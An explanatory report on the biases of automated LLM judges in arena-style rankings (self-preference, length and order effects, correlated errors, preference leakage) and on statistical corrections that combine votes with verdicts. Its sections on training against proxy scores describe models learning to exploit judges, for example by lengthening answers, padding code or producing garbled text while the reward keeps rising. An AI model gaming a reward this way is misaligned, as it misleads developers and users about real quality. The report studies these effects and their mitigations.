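Automated judges also make mistakes that voters don't. They tend to favour their own answers and those of related models, and changing the length, format or order of the answers can reverse their verdicts. Adding judges helps little when they all make the same mistakes, and a model trained to get high scores from a judge can learn to exploit those mistakes.

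### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than human voters do. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for it in 2023. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and an early version of Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The study had too little data to establish whether the effect was real.

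On 30 September 2026 Arena published a larger test, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year and researchers compared the verdicts with the votes. Arena (2026) reports that the judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so if voters chose a model's answers in 45% of its battles, the model would choose them in 76.5% when acting as judge. On the arena's scale, it would move from 35 points below its opponents to about 205 above them.

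Some of that increase may not come from judges favoring their own answers. Judges tend to produce more lopsided win rates than voters do, which also widens any lead their own answers have. If voters usually preferred the twelve models' answers too, this effect would account for part of the 70%.

Han and Kim, who summarise Arena's test, report that most of the judges also favoured sibling models and that the judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

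How bad that is depends on how divided people were about those battles. If 80% of people would have preferred the more popular answer in each battle, the judges must have unanimously picked the less popular one about a third of the time. If only 65% would have preferred it, the judges picked the less popular answer about 15% of the time, and even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would have agreed with just 65% of voters. Each battle got only one vote, so nobody can tell which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

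### Bias or better answers?

A model that wrote the best answers would choose its own most of the time even if it judged perfectly. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure of a judge's bias toward its own answers, the gap between the scores it gives them and those it gives other models' answers, mixes bias with quality. They compare the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality.

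*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much higher a judge scores its own answers than their quality would predict, using ratings from an independent source, such as a group of people, to measure quality. The estimate accounts for differences in how judges and people use the rating scale. Suppose people rate a judge's answers half a point above other models' answers, and the judge rates them a full point above. If the judge also doubles the gaps that people see between all the other models, the extra half point comes from how it uses the scale and isn't bias. Among the nine judges tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically overrated their own answers and those of their model families.

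Another method removes the difference in quality beforehand by pairing a judge's answer with another model's answer of almost the same measured quality. An unbiased judge should then choose its own answer about half the time. In a test of 20 models, the more capable ones often showed more self-preference, including some that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones. The method needs no human votes, but its results depend on how well the researchers measured quality.

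Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses mathematics, factual questions and code, where a judge that prefers its own correct answer is right. The preference counts as harmful only when the judge's own answer is wrong. The harm was greatest on questions the judge had got wrong, which is unsurprising, because a model that gives a false answer will probably also accept it when judging.

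That pattern can also suggest self-preference where there is none. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. If it chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and other models' wrong answers to the same kinds of question 38% of the time, almost all of the apparent self-preference is poor judging. When researchers applied this comparison to 37,448 queries in January 2026, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The other 49% may include real effects too small to detect, but they no longer count as evidence of self-preference.

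Some recent tests have found little self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026) found that it was weak or absent when four models revised text under instructions that can be checked (*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*). Garg (2026) found that judges favoured stories by their own model family only slightly (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*). Stories have no answer key, so the lack of one doesn't by itself produce strong self-preference.

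On arena battles, it helps to look at how several judges treat the same models. Han and Kim measured how many percentage points more (or less) often each judge favoured each developer's models than voters did:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
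| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

The judges' preferences clearly differ from voters', but they are only loosely related to which company made the judge. Google's Flash-Lite favoured Google's models, but Anthropic's Haiku favoured them almost as much and marked Anthropic's models down. OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's models more than any of Anthropic's own judges did.

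Opus and Sonnet seem more biased toward Anthropic's models. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth among nine models, while voters ranked it seventh. Random errors could explain part of this, though, because they raise the rankings of weak models, and voters had put Anthropic's models in the last three places.

The cause of a judge's bias hardly matters to a developer who only wants to predict votes. A judge that adds 10 points to one company's win rates will rank that company's models too high, whether the bias comes from detecting a related model or just from favouring the style. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since excluding a judge from battles that involve its own maker would not have reduced Luna's bias toward Claude.

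### Length, format and order

To measure sensitivity to presentation, researchers change something that shouldn't matter much and count how often the judge's verdict reverses. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in Seoul, did this in November 2026. The researchers started from 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatches between human and model judgments, drawn from five public datasets, and used them to look for features that mislead judges. They then rewrote answers to have each feature. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the average reversal rates:

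| Change to the answer | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The list format had the strongest effect of the five on GPT-4o, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts.

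Some reversals would happen without rewriting, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the cheaper Flash-Lite on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped about 3% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 6–8%. If the judges in *Auditing the Judge* were about as unstable, the effects of jargon and narrative structure could be mostly noise, but the effects of lists and length are far too large to be explained that way.

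A rewrite can also make an answer better, so people might have made some of the same reversals as the judges. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model. A broader test from March 2026, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, covered twelve biases, including length and position, and found severe effects in most of the judges it tried. The affected judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences, so such training doesn't remove the problem. Both models are also well behind the leaders of late 2026.

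Analysts can correct for some of this bias without retraining the judge. *Auditing the Judge* proposed a regression adjustment, similar to length control, that corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

Some judges are much more sensitive than others to the order of the answers. Han and Kim's five judges gave consistent verdicts in 78.5% (Luna) to 89.4% (Opus) of battles when the answers were swapped. Judges of edited images can do much worse. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), the order of the images often mattered more than their content to one judge, qwen3.5. Swapping the order reversed 60.9% of its verdicts, while repeating the same question reversed only 10.5%.

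Judging every pair in both orders stops this bias from helping one model, but it doesn't produce a usable verdict for pairs where the order decided the winner. If an analyst keeps only the pairs with the same winner both times, qwen3.5 yields about four usable verdicts for every ten pairs, so it needs about 2.5 times as many pairs as a judge unaffected by order and must judge each one twice. The remaining pairs are also likely to have the clearest differences, so win rates based on them alone would exaggerate the gaps between models. Counting the discarded pairs as ties would shrink those gaps.

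### Why nine judges can count as two

Taking the majority verdict of several judges is a good way to correct one judge's errors if the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges each picked the more popular answer 65% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would pick it 83% of the time.

In practice, judges' errors are related. *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine judges from seven model families, according to elmerdata.bearblog.dev's *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, so the overlap didn't come only from using several versions of one model. The judges had to decide whether one statement follows from another, a task with more definite answers than most arena prompts. Han and Kim report that the judges' errors were strongly correlated and that the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

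A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when r is 0, two when r is about 0.44, and one when r is 1. At a correlation of 0.44, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.3.

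Two votes are also no better than one for picking a winner. If two independent judges are each right 65% of the time and a coin flip settles their disagreements, the pair is still right 65% of the time.

In the last column of the table, some errors have a common cause. Every judge is wrong on the same 25% of battles, perhaps because the worse answer is longer. Each judge also errs independently on 13% of the remaining battles, so a single judge is still right on about 65% of all battles.

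| Judges on the panel | Majority correct, unrelated errors | Majority correct, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 72% |
| 9 | 83% | 75% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 75% |

Three judges help about equally whether or not they share errors, which can make a small panel look promising. Beyond three, adding judges who share errors improves the panel only up to a limit. The panel also becomes more unanimous as it grows, which makes the judges' shared mistakes look certain to be correct.

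Han and Kim's data are consistent with this. Careless voting may explain many of the disagreements with voters that the judges shared, but it is a less likely explanation for the Mistral and Alibaba results. All five judges rated both companies' models lower than voters did, by an average of 12 percentage points. For a model that wins half its battles with voters, that would lower its Arena score by about 85 points. These two models were in the middle of the voters' ranking, so random errors should hardly have moved them.

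A panel dilutes self-preference. If each of nine judges adds 18 percentage points to its own model's win rate and nothing to the others', each model gains only 2 points from the panel. But a model from a company with no judge on the panel gains nothing, so it falls slightly behind. This may partly explain the results for Mistral and Alibaba, since the judges all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

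### Judges that favour their students

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. The small model picks up the larger one's tendencies, and a judge that favors those tendencies will score it too highly. This is called preference leakage, after the title of a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. According to tianpan.co's *The LLM-as-Judge Ensemble That Agreed Because All Judges Were the Same Family* (2026), the term covers cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, where one descends from the other, and where both belong to the same family.

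In one experiment, researchers trained small models on answers from several larger ones, then had the larger models judge the small models' answers. In most pairings, the judges favoured the small models trained on their own answers.

Preference leakage is harder to avoid than ordinary self-preference. An analyst can easily see that Gemini shouldn't judge Gemini, but it is much harder to find out that an unrelated company trained its model on Gemini's answers, because companies seldom publish their training data in full. Arena-Hard's official judge is a version of Gemini, so such a model could have an unearned advantage on Arena-Hard that it wouldn't have with voters.

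A developer can also benefit without bad intentions. Gemini's answers may be the best available for the price, and the student may really have improved. The judge's score then combines that improvement with the extra points it gives for a familiar style, and only votes or an unrelated judge can begin to separate the two.

### Training on a proxy's scores

Developers also use proxies to train models, by making answers that a proxy scores highly more likely. Over thousands of prompts, this training reinforces whatever features raise the proxy's score, including features that should not raise it.

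Much of the apparent gain from choosing the answer that the proxy scores highest can be false. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and the proxy's score for each is its real quality plus a random error that is typically as large as the differences in quality between answers. On average, the top-scoring answer will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the typical answer, but its score will also include an error of about 1.25 standard deviations in its favour, so only half the apparent gain is real. If the errors are typically twice as large as the differences in quality, only a fifth of the gain is real.

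Random errors in a judge's scores make training less efficient, but it still moves in the right direction. A consistent error does more damage because the model being trained can learn to trigger it every time. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the model can make all its answers longer whether or not they improve. In extreme cases, judges have given high scores to worthless answers.

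In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues trained copies of a small model on different mixtures of data to test how much arena data might help. On Arena-Hard, the copy trained without arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% arena data won 49.9%. The paper presents this as evidence that developers with more access to the arena's data had a large advantage on its leaderboard.

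Arena objected that the result was not reliable evidence about votes, because Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, with "no human labels". This is a fair criticism of the number. The gain would equal about 205 points of Arena score if voters had produced it, but judges often exaggerate differences, and the training may have taught the model to score well with this judge in particular. Arena-Hard's prompts also come from the arena, so the test closely resembled the training data.

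The advantage could still be real despite this objection. Frick and colleagues had already trained a small Llama model on answers picked by a reward model, which raised its score with real voters by up to 38 points. In autumn 2026, Arena published two experiments of its own in which training on preferences worked.

### Votes as a reward for images

The clearer of the two is about image generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. They then used the reward model to train FLUX.2-dev, an existing image generator.

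When they trained with that reward alone, it kept rising, but the quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. The same thing happened with PickScore, a public reward model, so the problem wasn't specific to Arena's. They also observed that some reward models encouraged garbled text that nobody had asked for, and that training could make images more photographic even when the prompt was for a cartoon.

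A vote gives one verdict on a whole image. If someone asks for three cats and a red umbrella, and one image has better light but only two cats, the vote doesn't show whether the light or the missing cat decided it. A reward model trained on such votes learns a lot about what makes an image attractive but little about whether it shows the right number of objects.

Ban and colleagues therefore added two scores based on checklists. For 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote 182,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the image contained what the prompt asked for, and 26,000 about whether the image left out what it should, such as extra objects in a minimalist design. A second model answered the questions during training. The checks for unwanted additions applied only to prompts that called for a strict reading, since someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may be happy with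 an image that includes a woman walking along it.

They dealt with the known exploits differently. Each preference score measures how far an image is above or below average. If a detector finds a flaw such as garbled text, a positive score such as +1.5 drops to 0, and a negative score such as −0.5 stays the same. Images without garbled text get no bonus, because a bonus for passing the detector would give the model another reward to exploit.

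They then put the trained models on the arena:

| Model | Original Arena score | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 69 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | 20 |

The trained FLUX.2-dev should win about 60% of battles with the original, a large gain by the arena's standards. The gain for Ideogram 4 is much less certain. Its margin of error is about ± 14 points, so the true improvement could be anything from 6 points to 34. (Arena's announcement puts the trained FLUX.2-dev second on the live leaderboard, presumably among open models, since three proprietary ones scored higher in the paper's own list.)

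Training on a proxy can therefore win real votes as well as raise the proxy's score. But the preference reward was used together with checklists and detectors, so the gains don't show how many votes it would have won without them. The researchers could also guard only against exploits they had already noticed.

### Rewards from using the application

The November experiment addressed a different weakness, which is that many judges assess a website or game by reading its code, while people click through it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a computer-use agent, a model that operates a mouse and keyboard, try out each application and record what happened. A judge then read the record along with the code.

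The test used 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena, leaving out ties. With the code alone, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with voters 65.6% of the time. A screenshot raised that to 67.6%, and a record of the agent's actions raised it to 69.1%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the extra information made no statistically significant difference. A trained reward model improved from 68.2% to 70.2%, although its training votes were all older than the ones in the test.

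The improvements are modest, but the test set may understate the benefit. It contained only websites that built successfully, so a judge got no credit for noticing that an application failed to start.

The gains in training were clearer. Chi and colleagues trained a website-building model with a reward model that was given only records of the websites being used, not their code. The trained model's websites had a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher against the original model's. Arena reports the gain as 50 Arena points, roughly equivalent to a rise in win rate from 50% to 56.7%.

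Using the application helped mainly by keeping the model from gaming the reward. Training with a reward model that read only the code produced websites of comparable quality, but using the application cut the share of websites that failed to build by 7.2 percentage points and the growth in code length by 35.7%. A model can raise its score with extra code only if the judge reads the code.

Alibaba's Qwen team reported the same problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Models trained against judges that only read the code learned to raise their scores by writing more and more of it. Training against a judge that used the website avoided this. The team included this interactive judge in the training of Qwen3.7-Max, which ranked fourth on Arena's web development leaderboard at release, behind only Claude models. The judge was one part of a much larger training process, so its effect on the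 ranking is unknown.

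## Combining a few votes with many automated verdicts

A developer who has both votes and automated verdicts can use the votes to measure the judge's bias and then subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for research with few measurements and many predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. The method's confidence intervals are valid however the predictions were made.

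### Correcting a biased judge

The simplest version adds two averages:

estimate = average verdict over many battles + average of (vote − verdict) over the battles that have both

A win for model A counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose a judge compares A with B in 10,000 battles without votes and picks A in 60% of them, which would put A 70 points ahead in Arena score. The developer also has votes and verdicts for 400 other battles, drawn at random from the same source:

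| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter picks A | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Voter picks B | 82 | 102 | 184 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 400 |

Voters picked A in 54% of these 400 battles and the judge picked A in 63%, so the judge favoured A by 9 percentage points compared with the voters. Subtracting this difference from 60% gives 51%, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 points in score.

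If A's true share of the vote is θ and the judge overstates it by β, the first average tends towards θ + β and the second towards −β. Their sum therefore tends towards θ, whatever the size of β and whether it comes from self-preference, a bias towards long answers or anything else. This makes the estimate unbiased, so its errors would average out to zero if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, though any single estimate can still be off by chance.

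In this example, the estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 votes alone. It is less precise because the judge and the voter disagreed in 128 battles, and each disagreement moves the correction by a full win or loss. For two evenly matched models, this simple version is more precise than votes alone only if the judge agrees with voters more than 75% of the time, and most judges in recent tests did not agree that often.

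A better version starts from the votes and gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average vote + λ × (average verdict over the large set − average verdict over the battles with votes)

The judge's bias is in both averages inside the brackets, so it cancels out for any fixed λ. The remaining difference shows how lucky A was in the battles with votes. The judge picked A in 63% of those but only 60% of the others, so the voters' 54% is probably a little high too. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 53% with a standard error of 2.3 points.

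The estimate is unbiased only as a measure of what voters prefer. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that compares a correct but terse piece of code with a polished one that has a fatal bug. A coding expert picks the correct code 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each pick it 15% of the time. If the three judges are weighted equally, the correct code wins 31% of the verdicts. If voters had the same mix of tastes, the correction would pull even an expert judge's score towards the code with the bug.

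### How much the verdicts add

With unlimited automated verdicts, given the best weight, n votes produce as precise an estimate as n/(1 − r²) votes would alone, where r is the correlation between votes and verdicts. The same precision therefore takes fewer votes, and the share saved is r². The agreement rates in the table assume two evenly matched models, no ties and a judge that favours neither model.

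| Correlation r | Agreement with voters | What 1,000 votes are worth | Votes needed to detect a 10-point gap, head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1,100 | 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,330 | 7,100 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1,960 | 4,800 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5,260 | 1,800 |

General-purpose judges are still near the top of this table. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of the votes in a public set of about 55,000 arena battles, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If that figure leaves out ties, r is about 0.37 and 1,000 votes are worth about 1,160. At 75% agreement, the top of the range that Arena's claims suggest for its own reward model, they would be worth 1,330.

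Measured gains are about this size. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the weighted method on 16,000 arena battles between 20 models, hiding most of the votes and using GPT-4o mini's verdicts on all the battles. (Arena's AutoEval product works differently.) The verdicts made the remaining votes as informative as 20–25% more votes, and brought the rankings closer to the one from all the votes. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

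To rate all 20 models together, Boyeau and colleagues changed the quantity the Bradley–Terry fit minimises. The new quantity is the average penalty for predicting the votes badly, minus λ times the average penalty for predicting the judge's verdicts badly on the same battles, plus λ times the average penalty for predicting its verdicts badly on the battles without votes. This applies the same correction as before to the penalties instead of the win rates.

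Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the saving for one pair of models at a time and averaged it over 121 arena pairs:

| Judge | Votes saved | What 1,000 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (reward model) | 8.3% | 1,090 |
| GRM 2B (reward model) | 10.6% | 1,120 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 1,140 |
| GRM 2B, trained further on arena votes | 17.1% | 1,210 |
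| Skywork 8B, trained further on arena votes | 24.8% | 1,330 |

The extra training excluded every battle involving the model under test, so what the reward models learned carried over to a model they had not seen. Even after this training, the reward models estimated win rates poorly on their own and were useful only with the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also found that uncorrected verdicts could rank arena models in the wrong order. Its correction, which used votes on a tenth of the battles, improved the ranking in those cases.

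A developer could use the same few votes both to retrain the judge and to correct it, but the retrained judge would fit those votes better than new ones and so look less biased than it is. The method in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the votes into groups. It adjusts a copy of the judge on all the groups but one, uses the remaining group to correct that copy, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. It also gives the original judge and the adjustment separate weights so that, with enough votes, a bad adjustment can't make the estimate less precise than votes alone.

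Since the saving depends on r², developers can choose a judge by how many votes it would save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes this for machine translation, averaging r² over all pairs of systems. Squaring removes the sign, so a judge that reliably preferred the worse translation would save as much work as one that reliably preferred the better one, because developers could see from the votes that its verdicts needed reversing.

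### The factor-of-two limit

The gain has a theoretical limit when the judge is weaker than the model it evaluates. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider tasks in which a trusted human label marks each answer as a success or a failure. They assume that the judge agrees with these labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. Under that assumption r² can't exceed one half, so n labels combined with any number of the judge's verdicts are equivalent to at most 2n labels alone.

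Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge that is no more accurate marks its answers. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes. At best, it catches all 10 of the model's wrong answers and also marks 10 correct answers as wrong. Half the answers it marks as wrong are then correct, r² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the model's failures become rarer, this best-case value approaches 2 but never reaches it.

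The judge's 10 mistakes could also be on the same 10 answers where the model failed. The judge would then approve every answer and agree with the labels 90% of the time, but its verdicts would add no information.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same randomly sampled data than the weighted correction does, so a different formula can't overcome the limit.

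The assumption can fail if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the judge has been specially trained for the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it is judging could make each label worth up to 4. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, yes-or-no verdicts made labels worth more than 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped. When Claude judged GPT-4, a slightly weaker model, labels were worth more than 2 in only six subjects.

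The theorem's assumption fails for most arena ratings. A model that wins 55% of its battles satisfies it only if the judge agrees with voters at most 55% of the time, and most useful judges agree more often than that. But disagreement among voters also limits the gain. If even a judge that always picked the response most voters prefer could match only 80% of votes, r would be 0.6 in an even match and each vote would be worth 1.56 votes without a judge. Doubling the value of each vote would take about 85% agreement.

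Results from MT-Bench look more favourable but are a poor guide to arena ratings. Dorner and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's verdicts could make each expert verdict worth almost two for some models. On the same benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved only 11.9% of votes, which makes each remaining vote worth 1.14 votes. The results probably differ because Dorner and colleagues used the experts' majority verdict, dropped ties and pooled each model's battles against all its opponents. Pooling lets a judge raise its correlation with the experts just by recognising weak opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit already accounts for opponents' strength, so the lower figure is more relevant to an arena.

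### Why a few verdicts can still be enough

With 25 verdicts per pair, the two best judges in Han and Kim's study picked the voters' preferred model in 22 of 23 pairs. Combining those judges' verdicts with 25 votes would have made the votes about as informative as 30 votes alone. Both results can hold because 25 verdicts are enough only when the judge's bias is too small to change the winner, while the combined method works with any bias because it uses the votes to measure and correct it.

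Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and a judge prefers A 75% of the time. A majority of 25 verdicts will favour A more than 99% of the time, but a majority of 25 votes will favour A only 85% of the time. A different judge might prefer A only 45% of the time, and someone who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which judge to trust, no matter how many verdicts they collected. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a single judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time by 2,000 arena battles.

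A more accurate judge doesn't always rank models better. Dorner and colleagues simulated an MMLU judge that had the right answer to 60% of the questions and chose a random wrong option for the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, but as a judge it got the order of the top ten badly wrong because its mistakes weren't random.

Checking a judge on one pair of models saves no votes. If the judge agrees with voters 68% of the time, it takes about 490 votes to measure its bias to within 5 percentage points, but only about 380 to measure the win rate directly to the same precision.

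Checking an automated judge against human votes saves votes if the developer can rely on the result for other models. Han and Kim's 4,000 votes showed that Haiku and Flash-Lite ranked nine models well. A developer who assumes that these judges will treat a tenth model similarly can compare it with the others using a few of their verdicts. Arena makes a similar assumption when it scores new releases with a reward model trained on past votes. The factor-of-two theorem doesn't limit such methods, because it covers only methods that stay unbiased without assuming anything about the judge. But a judge checked on other models can still misjudge one with an unusual style.

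### Dividing the work between voters and judges

Arena's provisional automated scores are available sooner but don't reduce the number of votes needed. Until enough people have voted, each score includes any bias the reward model has for or against the model being scored.

Replacing the automated score too early could make a typical rating worse. By the earlier estimate, AutoEval's score is typically off by about 5.5 points per model, which makes it as precise as 4,000 votes. A score from 1,000 votes has a standard error of 11 points. If the two were weighted by their precision, the automated score would get four fifths of the weight at 1,000 votes, and the combined score for a typical model would be as precise as one from 5,000 votes. At 4,000 votes, the automated score would get half the weight, and the combined score would be as precise as one from 8,000. But if the reward model overrated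 an unusual model by 40 points, the combined score would still be 32 points too high after 1,000 votes and 20 too high after 4,000. It would be safer to drop the automated score as soon as it differed from the votes by more than chance could explain.

Automated shortlisting before a live test saves far more votes. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model and wants to detect differences of 20 points, which takes about 4,800 decisive votes per version. Testing all 20 would take 96,000 votes, while testing only the five that the reward model scored highest would take 24,000. The votes measure those five without the reward model's bias, but the best version may be among the 15 that were dropped. This is most likely when the versions are nearly equal, or when the best one has a style that the reward model underrates. Adding one or two randomly chosen rejects to the live test would give the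 developer some chance of noticing such a bias.

Operators could also let the judge settle the easy pairs and use votes for the pairs it can't separate. This would save few votes, because easy pairs don't need many. Suppose four pairs of models are 100, 50, 20 and 10 points apart. Settling all four with votes would take about 12,400 votes, and leaving the two widest gaps to a judge would save only 480, or 4%. The saving is larger if the site would otherwise give every pair the same number of votes, but operators can avoid that equal split without a judge, since a few hundred votes are enough to show which pairs are easy.

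The main danger is that a judge can pick the wrong model with high confidence, as Haiku and Flash-Lite both did on one of Han and Kim's pairs. Under this design, that pair would have received no votes, and the mistake would have stayed in the ranking. Operators can prevent this by giving every pair at least a small chance of being shown to voters and weighting the votes to compensate. If a pair is shown a tenth as often as others, each of its votes counts ten times as much. The estimate stays unbiased, but the heavily weighted votes make it noisier.

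A similar rule can be used to choose which verdicts to buy from a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested one for finding the top few models in a list. Modelling the judge's bias and choosing comparisons to identify the top group helped more together than the sum of their separate effects. For the same level of success, correcting a cheap judge cost less than using a frontier one, although the frontier judge found the whole top group for about 42 cents.

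Prediction-powered inference can run alongside any of these designs, but it needs extra battles for the judge to assess. An arena already has plenty, since probably at least five battles end without a vote for every one that ends with one. With five extra battles per vote and r at 0.5, each vote would be worth 1.26 votes, close to the 1.33 possible with unlimited verdicts. But visitors decide when to vote, and if they tend to leave when both answers look alike, the battles without votes aren't a random sample, and a correction measured on the others may not apply to them. Boyeau and colleagues warn that this can make the confidence intervals invalid, and they offer a version that adjusts for differences in the kinds of battle.

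Generating new battles avoids this problem but costs too much for most ratings. At the prices estimated earlier, the answers for 10,000 battles between leading models cost about $2,000. If r is 0.5, automated verdicts on those battles would make a rating from 1,000 votes as precise as one from about 1,290, and the arena could collect 290 more votes for about $350. Paying for the battles makes sense only if the developer can't wait for those votes.
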